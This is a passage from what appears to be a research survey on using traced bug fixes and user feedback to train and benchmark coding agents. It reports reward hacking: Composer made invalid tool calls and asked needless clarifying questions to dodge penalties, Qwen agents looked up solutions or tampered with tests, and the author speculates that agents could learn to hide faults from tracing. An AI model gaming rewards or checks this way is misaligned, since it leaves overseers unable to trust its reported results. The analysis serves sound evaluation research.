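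How long a study waits for fixes also affects how many departures it finds. In *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that, among fixed security flaws in the Linux kernel, fewer than 3% lasted less than a month and 68% lasted more than a year. A user will probably notice a missing page button much sooner than a security flaw. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, but the study stopped at 30 days, so it cannot show how many came later.

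### When departures are rare

A study could label every commit instead of starting from fixes, for example by asking a language model whether each commit looks like a departure. The two error rates that matter are then sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, the share of non-departures that the method labels correctly.

Suppose that 5% of commits are departures, and that the method has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. For 1,000 commits, the results would be:

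| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Other commits | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The method flags 125 commits (12.5%), and only 30 of those flags (24%) are right. Most are wrong because the method also flags one in ten of the commits that don't depart from user intent, and there are 19 times as many of those as departures.

Reducing false alarms would improve precision far more than catching more departures would. Raising sensitivity to 0.9 would increase precision from 24% to 32%, while raising specificity to 0.99 would increase it to 76%.

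The precision also depends on how common departures are in a project. With the original error rates, it would be about 6% if 1% of commits were departures and 60% if 20% were. Precision measured on one project therefore may not hold for another.

SZZ shows the same effect. *The impact of changes mislabeled by SZZ on just-in-time defect prediction* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2019) compared the original SZZ's labels with those of RA-SZZ, the variant that filters out refactoring, and treated RA-SZZ as correct. In the Tuscany project, the original wrongly flagged only 4% of the clean changes, but these made up 41% of everything it flagged. Across the ten projects in the study, the share of flags that were wrong ranged from 25% to 44%.

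### Blaming one commit, estimating a rate and comparing agents

Labeling a particular commit a departure requires high precision. If 24% of the flags are right, telling a developer that the agent ignored their request whenever a commit is flagged would be wrong about three times out of four. The flags could still provide a shortlist for a person to read. In the example, the 125 flagged commits include 30 departures, compared with about six in a random sample of 125.

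Estimating how often an agent departs from intent does not require knowing which flags are right. It does require knowing the method's error rates. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, gives the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.125 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.025 / 0.5 = 5%, the correct rate.

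The correction is very sensitive to the specificity when departures are rare. The same 12.5% flag rate would imply a true rate of about 1% if the specificity were 0.88, and almost 9% if it were 0.92. A researcher who had measured the specificity to within two points could therefore say little about the true rate.

The formula can also give a negative answer when the method flags a smaller share of commits than its assumed false alarm rate, for instance because the specificity figure comes from a different kind of project. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the method flags departures and other commits equally often, and the formula divides by zero.

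Even if the error rates are known exactly, the correction magnifies chance variation. With 1,000 commits, the flagged rate has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The correction divides by 0.5, which doubles that margin, so the estimate would be 5%, give or take about four points.

A simpler calculation multiplies the flagged rate by the precision. In the example, 12.5% × 0.24 = 3%, the rate of departures the method found. This is a minimum because it excludes departures the method missed. *Who Finishes the Job?* makes a similar adjustment, reducing its rate of verified fixes for agents from 4.5% to 4.1%.

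Comparing two agents is easier in one respect, because some errors affect both. Suppose agent A departs from intent in 10% of its commits and agent B in 5%. With a sensitivity of 0.6 for both, the results depend on the specificity:

| | True rate | Specificity | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10% | 0.90 | 15.0% |
| Agent B, same specificity | 5% | 0.90 | 12.5% |
| Agent B, lower specificity | 5% | 0.85 | 17.3% |

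If the error rates are the same for both agents, A still looks worse, but only 1.2 times as bad instead of twice as bad. The false alarms add a similar amount to each agent's figure, which shrinks the ratio between them. This is probably why removing false candidates in *Who Finishes the Job?* raised the odds ratio from 1.41 to 1.62.

If the method makes more false alarms about B, the better agent looks worse. This could easily happen with SZZ. Fan and colleagues found that the changes SZZ wrongly flagged were larger than the bug-introducing changes it missed, so an agent that makes large commits would probably be wrongly blamed more often. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give the right answer for both agents, but only with separate error rates for each.

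Unlike equal specificity, equal precision leaves the ratio between two groups' rates unchanged. If 90% of the flags are right for both groups, removing the wrong ones lowers both rates by 10%. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, adjusting for precision barely changed the ratio between agents and people, from 1.57 to 1.59. But the paper checked only 30 accepted fixes in each group, so the precision for either group could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%.

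### Training on noisy labels

Researchers have for years used SZZ labels to train models that predict which new changes will introduce bugs. Wrong labels have often harmed these models less than expected, but the tests of this effect have a weakness.

Fan and colleagues trained models on labels from four versions of SZZ, using 126,526 changes. They found that the original SZZ's errors hardly reduced the models' accuracy compared with training on RA-SZZ's labels, while AG-SZZ's errors reduced it by 1% to 5%. AG-SZZ missed 30% of the bug-introducing changes, compared with 15% for the original, and the researchers attribute the larger loss of accuracy to these omissions.

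However, with a model trained on the original SZZ's labels, a developer who inspected everything the model flagged would have read 9% to 10% more lines of clean code. SZZ had wrongly labeled large changes as bug-introducing, so the model had learned to flag them.

Fan and colleagues also took their test labels from RA-SZZ, which weakens their result. In Kondo and colleagues' later test, only about a quarter of RA-SZZ's flags were correct, no better than the original SZZ. Fan and colleagues therefore showed that two versions of SZZ produce similar models, but not that either model is accurate.

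In November 2026, Tran and colleagues made a broader comparison, training 840 models to predict security flaws using 28 sets of labels from OpenSSL and Linux. How they found the fixes mattered more than how they traced them. When a developer could inspect only 5% to 20% of commits, models trained on fixes from official records found 38.2% of the flawed commits on average, compared with 34.2% for fixes found by keyword. Across tracing methods, the average varied only from about 36% to 37%.

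Accurate tracing may still matter. All the models were poor at sorting flawed commits from clean ones, scoring about 0.05 at best on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so bad labels could not have lowered the scores much. Every training set also included the available hand-made labels, which would have made the tracing methods look more alike. Labels from LLM4SZZ worked slightly better than those from the original SZZ for finding the faulty lines within a commit.

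Another approach is to remove examples whose labels are probably wrong before training. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that ranks the lines deleted in a fix by how likely each is to have caused the bug. Confident learning trains a simple model on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. It discards an example when the simple model confidently predicts a different label from the one the example has.

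This raised the share of bug-introducing commits ranked first from 0.807 to 0.827. Six other cleaning methods scored between 0.784 and 0.798, worse than no cleaning, perhaps because they threw away good examples. People had already checked the data by hand, so there may have been few wrong labels to remove. Sun and colleagues did not test the method on raw SZZ output, where it might help more.

This kind of cleaning is unlikely to fix labels of departure, because it works when a mislabelled example looks different from others with the same label. In the export example, all three possible requests led to the same commit, so nothing in the code could reveal a wrong label. If half of the traced bugs are ordinary coding errors, a model trained on them will learn to predict bugs in general, even if they are all labelled as departures.

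### How many labels to check by hand

The usual way to estimate precision is to check a random sample of the flagged commits. For a margin of error of five points either way, with 95% confidence, the sample size is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / 0.05²

Here p is the expected precision. The formula gives 385 commits if p is 0.5, 340 if p is 0.33, and 163 if p is 0.12. Since 0.5 is the worst case, someone with no estimate of p should plan for 385.

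Comparing agents takes more work because each agent needs its own sample. To estimate the difference between two agents' precision to within five percentage points, a study would need up to 769 flagged commits from each.

The people checking the labels need the conversations as well as the code. Otherwise they will have to infer the user's intent from the code alone, as the method does. A larger sample reduces chance variation, but it does not correct guesses that are biased in the same direction.

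Checking flagged commits also doesn't reveal how many departures were missed, and researchers need that number to estimate sensitivity. In the earlier example, the 875 unflagged commits contain only 20 departures. To find 100 missed departures, someone would have to read roughly 4,400 unflagged commits, along with the request behind each one.

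## Using history signals to train agents

Cursor and Alibaba's Qwen Team have both trained coding agents on how users reacted to the agents' work, and report improvements. Neither describes training on bug fixes traced through version history. Traced fixes could also be used for training, but they arrive later than user reactions, are more often misleading, and miss some kinds of mistake almost entirely.

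### Ways to use a signal

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. If somebody knows that C2, the agent's commit in the export example, was a mistake, they can use that knowledge in at least four ways:

| Form | How training uses it | In the export example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The model attempts a task and gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely | C2 gets a lower score than a commit that needed no repair |
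| Preference pair | The model learns to favour one of two answers to the same request | The programmer's repair beats the agent's version |
| Filter | Training drops bad examples or gives them less weight | The model never learns to copy C2 |
| Correction at the faulty step | Training changes the model's behaviour only where it went wrong | The model learns to keep the archived orders when it writes its plan |

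In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) get three training signals from a single user edit: a preference pair, an example to copy, and a reward that falls as the user changes more of the text. Which signal works best depends on the user, the data and the model, so they train a model on each signal and choose among the models by how much users edit their outputs. In tests with simulated users, this did better than relying on one signal.

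A reward based on edit size would penalize C2 only lightly because the programmer deleted just two short lines. But those lines had removed every archived order from the export.

A single reward for a long session also gives little idea of which step was wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error, then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely affects the final reward. To correct it, Cursor adds a hint at that turn listing the available tools and measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model, for that turn only, to produce the probabilities it had with the hint when the hint is absent.

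In the export example, the hint might be a reminder that the user wanted to keep the archived orders. A traced commit doesn't show that the user made this request or which turn the agent departed from it, so somebody would have to find out both before writing the hint.

### A preference pair from the export example

Suppose the programmer had asked, "Speed up the export, but keep the archived orders." The rejected answer in the pair is the function just before the repair:

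```
def export_orders(db, out):
    for row in db.orders():
        if row.archived:
            continue
        out.write(to_csv(row))
```

The preferred answer is the function just after it:

```
def export_orders(db, out):
    for row in db.orders():
        out.write(to_csv(row))
```

Both versions are from after the automatic formatter ran. If the rejected answer were the agent's original text, with its two-space indentation, the pair would also teach the model to prefer four spaces.

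The pair correctly teaches the model not to skip archived orders. But the preferred answer is the function as it was before the agent edited it, so it is no faster. A model that learned to copy the repair would leave the code unchanged when asked to speed it up. Misra and colleagues point out that users may only partly improve an answer, in which case a preference pair is safer than an example to copy.

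Now suppose the request was "Export active orders only", and the programmer changed their mind in June. The pair would contain the same two functions, but the rejected one would now follow the instruction. The model would learn to export every order when a user asks for active ones. With enough pairs like this, it might learn to ignore explicit limits more generally.

The theory behind this use of edits assumes that the request stays the same. For two versions A and B of an answer, it assumes:

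chance of editing A into B / chance of editing B into A = probability of B under the ideal model / probability of A under the ideal model

All four quantities refer to one request. In May, the programmer would have edited the full export into the active-only one. In June they did the reverse, because they now wanted something else.

Training sets mined from commits avoid this contradiction by using requests written afterward to fit the changes. In *Commit-Instruct*, the method in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), a language model writes an instruction based on a commit's before and after versions, and the after version is treated as the better answer. For the June repair, the model might write "include archived orders in the export". That pair would be correct, but an agent couldn't learn from it how to interpret "speed up the export".

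In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) use this approach on a much larger scale, with more than 350,000 preference pairs, many of them from commits. They select merged changes that nobody reverted, then use several language models to discard those with mixed purposes or no clear intent. Another model writes the instructions.

The largest scoring model trained on commits picked the better code in 91.8% of test pairs, compared with 81.2% for Athene-RM-70B, a strong existing model. Models can therefore learn a lot about code quality from commits. But this model learned to judge correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security, not whether the code was what somebody had asked for.

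### Cursor's rewards from live use

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its Composer model on its users' reactions. They argue that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating a user. Cursor still relies heavily on simulation, and its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale training in environments that imitate real sessions.

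In each round of live training, Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current model. It turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, checks that the new version does not score worse on its tests, and releases it. A round takes about five hours.

Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users:

| Measure | Change |
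|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

The post doesn't give the reward formula, but presumably an edit that persists raises the reward and a dissatisfied reply lowers it. It also omits how long an edit had to persist, how many users took part, and whether the percentages are relative. The changes are modest, though they would add up over millions of sessions. If the rewards use these two measures, the results show that the model improved at what Cursor rewarded, which may differ slightly from what users want.

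Composer learned two ways to exploit the rewards. In one, it made invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor originally discarded any example with such a call instead of giving it a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The model also learned to game the reward by asking the user needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it asked questions to put off risky edits. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

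Some clarifying questions are useful. When the developer in the earlier example asked "could we paginate?", a question about page controls would have prevented the misunderstanding. The reward didn't distinguish such questions from ones the agent asked only to avoid a risk.

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a bug fix can come weeks later. At one new version every five hours, Cursor could release about 100 in three weeks, so the fix would often correct an edit suggested by a version that users no longer had.

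Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older version's output is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Late fixes are therefore poorly suited to this kind of live training, though they could still help train a later model on a large set of old examples. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off more generally in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*. An agent that learns from feedback immediately may rely on incomplete evidence, while one that waits can check the evidence but delays any benefit.

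### The Qwen Team's experiment

*The Verification Horizon*, published by Alibaba's Qwen Team in June 2026, argues that tests and other automatic checks can only approximate what a person wants. One of its experiments treats the user as the verifier, using sessions between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company.

A language model, Qwen-Plus, classified each user message as positive, negative or neutral feedback on the assistant's previous response. It quoted the words that supported each label and chose neutral in unclear cases. It also recorded whether the feedback was fair, because a user may reject work that followed the instructions.

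This produced labels for 125,528 sessions. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Complaints were mostly about execution errors (56.6%), followed by misunderstandings (21.1%), omissions (8.9%) and unrequested actions (6.3%).

The model rated 98.9% of the users' verdicts as reasonable and flagged only about 0.8% of the negative ones as unfairly blaming the assistant. These figures may be too optimistic. The model labelled "Cancel the timer approach" as evidence of a misunderstanding and "Revert to the previous colors" as evidence of an unrequested action. A user who had changed their mind could have written either message, although the model also had the earlier messages as context.

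The team then trained models on these sessions in three ways. Plain fine-tuning taught the model to copy every response. Reweighted fine-tuning did the same but gave positive responses a weight of 1.2, neutral ones 1.0 and negative ones 0.8. The third method, Span-KTO, calculated a score for each response that had a positive or negative label:

score = sum over tokens of (log probability under the model being trained − log probability under the original model)

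Training raised this score for responses users liked and lowered it for those they rejected. The model still learned to copy the neutral ones.

| Benchmark | Plain fine-tuning | Span-KTO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% | 5.6 |
| Aone-bench (private) | 14.8% | 28.1% | 13.3 |
| OctoBench | 62.3% | 67.4% | 5.1 |

The plain model learned from the same sessions, so the 13.3-point gain came from how the training used the feedback, not from extra data. However, the comparison uses the best saved version of each model, so the results may look slightly better than they would in practice.

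Filtering out negative responses by giving them a weight of zero lowered the average score on three SWE-bench benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. A weight of 0.5 did even worse, at 35.1%, but a weight of 0.8 raised the score to 44.4%. The rejected responses evidently contained useful work. Dropping every agent commit that later needed a fix could also discard useful work, since a large commit may contain only a few bad lines.

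It is less clear that the model became better at understanding requests. On SWE-bench Verified tasks that the models failed to solve, Span-KTO's largest improvements over plain fine-tuning were in efficiency (34.5%) and communication (26.5%). It also improved on execution errors by 13.9%.

### Learning from the user's next message

It is also possible to skip the labels and learn directly from what the user says next. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers yes but adds a full sentence, and the user complains. The method shows the model this complaint alongside the original question and checks how the probability of each token in its answer changes:

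token score = log (probability given the request and the user's reply / probability given the request alone)

The extra words become less likely once the complaint is in the model's context, so they get negative scores and training discourages them. The model's own probabilities therefore identify which part of its answer was at fault. When a user moves on to something unrelated, such as asking for 27 × 4 after requesting an email, the scores are close to zero and training barely changes the model.

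Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on about 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and it improved on the other benchmarks too. When they used randomly chosen conversations instead, the gains were smaller, and the model's score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4. The conversations came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so feedback on one model's work can help train another, which is encouraging for the use of late bug fixes.

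In another test, a simulated user reversed their preferences after 250 interactions, for example from casual to professional answers, and the model quickly adapted. This is useful for lasting preferences, but it doesn't solve the problem of a programmer changing their mind about a request. If the programmer had asked for active orders only and then replied "include the archived ones after all", the reply would make the two lines that skip archived orders less likely, so training would discourage them even though they did exactly what the first message asked.

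Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found signs of this problem. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or starting from the original request. A scoring model given only the original request rated the answers that used the complaint higher 19% of the time. Even when it was also given the complaint, it rated them higher only 48% of the time.

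Liu and colleagues then trained two small models on the rewritten answers. Using the complaints improved results on short questions in three of four comparisons, but worsened them on longer, more detailed questions in all four. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess what users have left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely. This is a serious risk for preference pairs built from later repairs, because the original instructions may have been clear and the repair may reflect a new wish.

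### Three tests of a traced commit

*The Verification Horizon* judges a training signal by its scalability, faithfulness and robustness. The same tests show where traced commits might be useful.

A signal is scalable if someone can produce it cheaply in large amounts. SZZ costs almost nothing to run, and tracing a million fixes with Claude Code would cost about $166,000 at the price given earlier, which a large AI company could easily afford. But the model also needs the request behind each commit, which favours companies that hold logs of those requests.

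Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the signal reflects. Traced commits do poorly, since only about one in three of their departure labels is likely to be right. A reply during the session at least comes from the person who made the request. It makes sense to use later repairs to find sessions worth reading, then take the training signal from the request in the log.

A signal is robust if it stays accurate while a model is learning to score well on it. Labels on old commits have one advantage, which is that the model in training cannot change what happened to those commits. Rewarding an agent during live use for commits that need no later fix would be much riskier, because the agent's own habits would affect which faults people found and whether tracing linked those faults to its commits.

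### Random errors and systematic errors

Cursor's experience suggests that a noisy signal can still work. Jackson and colleagues say their rewards need large batches of data before the model makes progress. Random errors tend to average out in large batches.

Suppose approach A gives users what they want 60% of the time and approach B 50% of the time. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, A will seem right 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) and B 50% of the time. A still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from ten points to four, so detecting it takes about six times as much data.

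More data does not help if the labelling errors favour one kind of behaviour. Suppose 10% of an agent's additions are unwanted, and 10% of the things it leaves out should have been included. If line tracing finds half of the unwanted additions but none of the wrong omissions, because fixing an omission only adds lines, the labels will give an error rate of 5% for additions and zero for omissions. A model trained on these labels would learn to leave things out, and more examples labelled the same way would reinforce that tendency.

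User feedback has its own biases. Liu and colleagues found that people often praised a model for going along with a harmful request. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

Combining signals can correct some of these biases. For example, the Qwen Team's users complained about omissions, so conversations could supply examples that tracing misses. Combining them helps less when both miss the same problems, as with code that nobody reads.

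An edit can persist because the user was happy with it or because they never looked at it. Cursor's results are somewhat reassuring because dissatisfied replies fell while more edits persisted. But a user who doesn't read the code has no reason to complain about it. The Qwen Team's approach is more cautious because it treats ambiguous reactions as neutral rather than as approval. Another option is to count surviving code as a success only when there is some sign that the user read it, such as a review comment or an edit to a neighbouring line.

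### Faults that nobody traces

An agent rewarded when no later fix can be traced to its code might learn to make its faults harder to notice. This is an inference from how tracing works and from what Composer did, because none of these studies trained an agent on such a reward.

An agent would have fewer fixes traced to it if, for example, it deleted lines instead of adding them, tidied its code soon after writing it, or left faults that appeared only after people had stopped looking for fixes. The agent would not have to plan any of this, because training would reinforce any habit that went with fewer traced fixes. Composer similarly asked needless questions, which let it avoid edits that could lose it points.

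Jackson and colleagues reply that cheating is harder to get away with in live use. A model that cheats on a simulated task gets a higher score, but real users notice when they aren't getting what they need. Each attempt to cheat then becomes a bug report that Cursor can use to improve the training. This is a good answer for broken tool calls, but not for faults that earn a reward because users don't notice them.

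Monitoring the agent's work can also help. When the Qwen Team trained agents on tests, some found the solution online or tampered with the tests. After the team added a check on task quality and a monitor for such behaviour, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But quietly omitting part of a request may not leave as obvious a trace in the session log as looking up an answer does. Until someone tests this, it would be safer to use traced fixes to identify common mistakes in old commits than to reward an agent for having no such fixes.

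### Corrections outside the weights

A correction can change how an agent behaves later without changing the model's weights. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, a tool that lets a user go back to an earlier point in an agent's work and take the work in a different direction. If the user accepts the new result, VibeTrace compares the two versions and writes a reusable instruction, called a skill. In one case, the skill was to confirm the visual style with the user before building a web page, and the agent did so on the next similar project.

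This skill encourages clarifying questions, which Composer overused, but it applies only to web pages whose style is undecided. It is also written in plain language, so the user can read and change it.

Zhou and colleagues note that changes to a model's weights are harder to trace to a particular lesson and harder to reverse. If a traced repair led to a skill such as "always include archived orders in exports", a programmer who had only changed their mind could see the mistake and delete the skill. If the same repair became one preference pair among 350,000, the programmer would probably never know it had affected the model.

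## Using history signals to evaluate agents

Even if traced commits are too unreliable for training, a few hundred traced departures could make a useful test of coding agents, because people can check a set that small by hand. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Several benchmarks from 2026 use recorded or simulated users, and they have had many of the problems that a test built from version history would face.

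### From a traced commit to a test item

Take the version of the export example in which the programmer asked, "Speed up the export, but keep the archived orders." Someone has traced the June repair, C4, back to the agent's commit, C2, and confirmed from the session log that the agent broke the instruction. They can turn this into a test item in three steps:

1. Restore the repository to its state when the programmer sent the request.
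2. Give a new agent the same request, along with any earlier messages and project rules it depends on.
3. Check whether the new agent's code still exports archived orders, and whether it is faster.

The commit before C2 is C1, but the files may have changed between C1 and the request. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that the user changed the repository in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions. If the user had not committed such an edit and the log doesn't contain it, the restored project will differ from the one the user was talking about.

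The third step needs both checks because an agent that changed nothing would still export the archived orders. The programmer's own fix would fail the speed check for the same reason.

In most coding benchmarks, the main tests fail on the starting code and pass once the agent has done the task. The archived-orders test passes at C1, fails at C2 and passes again at C4, so it works as a regression test. In the pagination case, a test for page controls would follow the usual benchmark pattern, because the site never had page controls.

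Whoever builds the test also has to decide how much of the conversation to include. In the earlier variation, the programmer missed a step in the agent's plan and typed "go ahead". A test item that includes the plan checks whether a new agent notices another agent's mistake, while one that starts from the first message checks whether the new agent makes the mistake itself. If the request was only "Speed up the export", a new agent might sensibly ask about archived orders, so the test needs a person or simulated user to answer.

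Cursor already builds tasks for its benchmark, CursorBench, with a tool that traces committed code back to the agent request behind it, according to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026). A test of departures from user intent needs the same link, but would start from commits that somebody later had to repair. Version 4.0 of CursorBench added problems on understanding intent. Cursor's best listed result is 57.8%, for Claude Opus 5.5, but that score covers every kind of task in the benchmark.

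### Checking the items by hand

Before using an item, someone needs to confirm that:

- the agent's work conflicted with what the user wanted at the time
- the agent wrote the lines in question
- the restored project runs without private accounts or services
- the test rejects the old agent's code but accepts different ways of meeting the request
- nothing in the test environment gives away the later complaint

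Few sessions are likely to qualify. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions (0.97%) into test tasks. For SWE-chat, the figure was 48 of 5,851. At that rate, the almost 18,000 sessions now in SWE-chat would yield about 150 tasks, and not all of those would involve a departure from user intent.

A few hundred items are still enough for many comparisons. With 300 items, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and evaluators can reuse the items for every new agent. Training needs more data because it has to change how a model behaves on requests that nobody has collected, and a model trained on only 300 items might just memorise them. That is why the Qwen Team used 125,528 sessions. Nobody could check that many by hand, but one person could check 300 items in about two months, at an hour each.

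### Benchmarks with recorded or simulated users

SWE-Together lets new agents redo recorded sessions with a simulated user. SWE-INTERACT (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) takes existing single-request tasks and has a simulated user reveal the requirements gradually. UserSWE (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who describe a bug over the course of a conversation, with varying clarity and sometimes with a wrong guess about the cause. In SWE-Touch (Tan and colleagues), the simulated user edits the code while the agent is working.

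| Benchmark | Source of tasks | How it represents intent | How it scores success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Together | 109 recorded sessions | The user's later messages, with conditions for sending each one | A language model checks the final code against goals fixed in advance |
| SWE-Interact | 75 tasks from three benchmarks | The full task description, revealed in stages | The original benchmarks' tests and scoring guides |
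| UserSWE | 22 tasks from repository histories, 50 from other benchmarks | Facts from the bug report, plus right and wrong ideas about the cause | Tests after every turn, with two language models reviewing the verdict |
| SWE-Touch | 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in the main test | The bug report, which the user's edit contradicts | The original tests |

Claude Opus 4.8 did best on SWE-Together, passing 63% of its runs, and MiniMax 2.7 did worst, passing 40%. The benchmark also counts how often the simulated user has to correct the agent, with a hint counting as a fifth of a correction. Opus needed 1.38 corrections per run and MiniMax needed 2.17. SWE-Together comes closest of the four to measuring pushback, although its count includes complaints about ordinary bugs.

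The code from the original sessions passed only about 78% of the time. Roughly 35% of the goals it missed concerned the agent's conduct, such as finding the cause of a problem before editing, which cannot be judged from the finished code. A test for departures from user intent that scored only the code would also miss violations of rules about how to work.

SWE-Interact shows how much harder tasks become when a simulated user gives the requirements in stages. The simulated user imitates a common type of user in SWE-chat, the expert who sends short messages and criticises details. Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had the full description at the start, but 26.7% with the simulated user. GPT-5.5 dropped from 48.0% to 24.7%.

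Raghavendra and colleagues had a language model label the reasons for 287 failed attempts. Coding errors and forgotten requirements each accounted for about a third of the labels, and misinterpretations for about 14%. Forgotten requirements and misinterpretations are both departures from intent, and together they made up nearly half of the labels. In another 12%, the benchmark was at fault because the simulated user had never mentioned the missing requirement.

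Results also varied with the model that simulated the user. Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks when Opus 4.7 simulated the user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. That gap is larger than the one between the two best agents, though with 75 tasks, some of it could be chance.

UserSWE's results depend on how long the conversation lasts. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 31.9% of the tasks in one turn, compared with 12.5% for GPT-6-Astra. By the eighth turn, GPT-6-Astra had solved 81.9% and Fable 76.4%. A test of departures from user intent should therefore report the first attempt separately, because an agent that gets everything right after three complaints still misunderstood the user at first.

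UserSWE's 22 tasks from repository histories each involve two bugs that a maintainer had recorded as related. In six tasks, work on one bug had exposed the other. These links come from people who knew the project, so UserSWE doesn't need line tracing, but it can only use bugs that somebody linked.

In SWE-Touch, the simulated user's conflicting edits lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models, from 1.3 points for GPT-5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Edits that helped with the task made almost no difference, so the interruption itself did not cause the losses. Tan and colleagues examined runs that failed with the conflicting edit on tasks the same model had solved without it. In 63.3% of these runs, the agent had left the user's conflicting code in place.

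The benchmark counts this as a failure because the original tests still define success. But a real user who edits the code halfway through may have changed their mind, in which case the agent would be right to keep the edit. SWE-Touch measures whether agents notice a conflict, but not whether they resolve it the way the user would want.

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, come closest to testing whether an agent repeats a departure. They used 89 recorded sessions in which the user had pushed back on something. For each session, they ran one agent with instructions to repeat the actions that the user had objected to, and the same agent with instructions to avoid them. They scored each run by the share of the user's goals it met, adjusted for how many messages the simulated user had to send:

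score = goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

Neither count includes the opening request. If the simulated user is realistic, the agent that avoids the unwanted actions should usually score higher. Under Kim and colleagues' simulator, that agent won 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Under three other simulator designs, including those from SWE-Together and SWE-Interact, it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, not significantly better than chance.

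In 96.1% of SWE-Together's replays, the simulated user let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in. This is surprising because people had found it hard to tell its simulated users from real ones. But the simulator relies on messages from the recorded session, and often none of them fitted when a new agent did something different. When a person has already confirmed a departure from user intent, checking the code for it directly is safer than waiting for a simulated user to complain.

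### Answers in the repository and in training data

If the test environment still contains C4, the new agent can read the repair. The commit message might even be "restore the archived orders I told the agent to keep".

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar leak. An agent had to repair a regression in a Go package that removes dangerous code from web pages. It searched the Git log for the bug report's number and found the original fix. A developer might reasonably have done the same, so the fault was in the test environment.

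Such leaks can raise scores. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that many environments in SWE-bench Multilingual contained commits from after the starting point, including the official fixes. Removing these commits lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8.0 points and Kimi 2.6's by 5.0. None of the eight models scored higher after the removal.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) warns that after the main branch is moved back to an earlier commit, later work can survive in other branches, in tags and in Git's record of where branches used to point. The vulnerability benchmark avoids this by replacing the history with a single commit. In a test of departures from user intent, that would remove useful evidence, since earlier commits can show an agent how the user likes things done.

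*SWE-Time* (2026) asks agents to find the commit that caused a regression. It keeps the history up to a cutoff chosen for each case and hides the answer that developers later found. A test of departures from user intent could do the same, with the cutoff at the time of the user's request.

The Qwen Team removed later commits from its training tasks, but agents still searched the history in 21.11% of attempts. Searching didn't help them. They succeeded in 56.55% of those attempts, compared with 59.99% overall. Agents retrieved a copy of the solution in 4.32% of attempts and succeeded in 72.34% of those, so internet access needs limiting too.

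A sealed environment does not help if the model saw the answer in training. The training data might include the repair if the repository is public, and it might also include the user's complaint if the sessions are public. The best protection is to use private projects, or sessions recorded after the model's training cutoff.

Some benchmarks generate new tasks instead. *SWE-Future* (2026) forecasts the kinds of work a project will need and creates tasks to match, while *SWE-Journey* (2026) generates long tasks for simulated users based on real interactions. This reduces the risk of leaks, but no real user made these requests, so there is no record of an agent misunderstanding them.

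### Faults that somebody noticed

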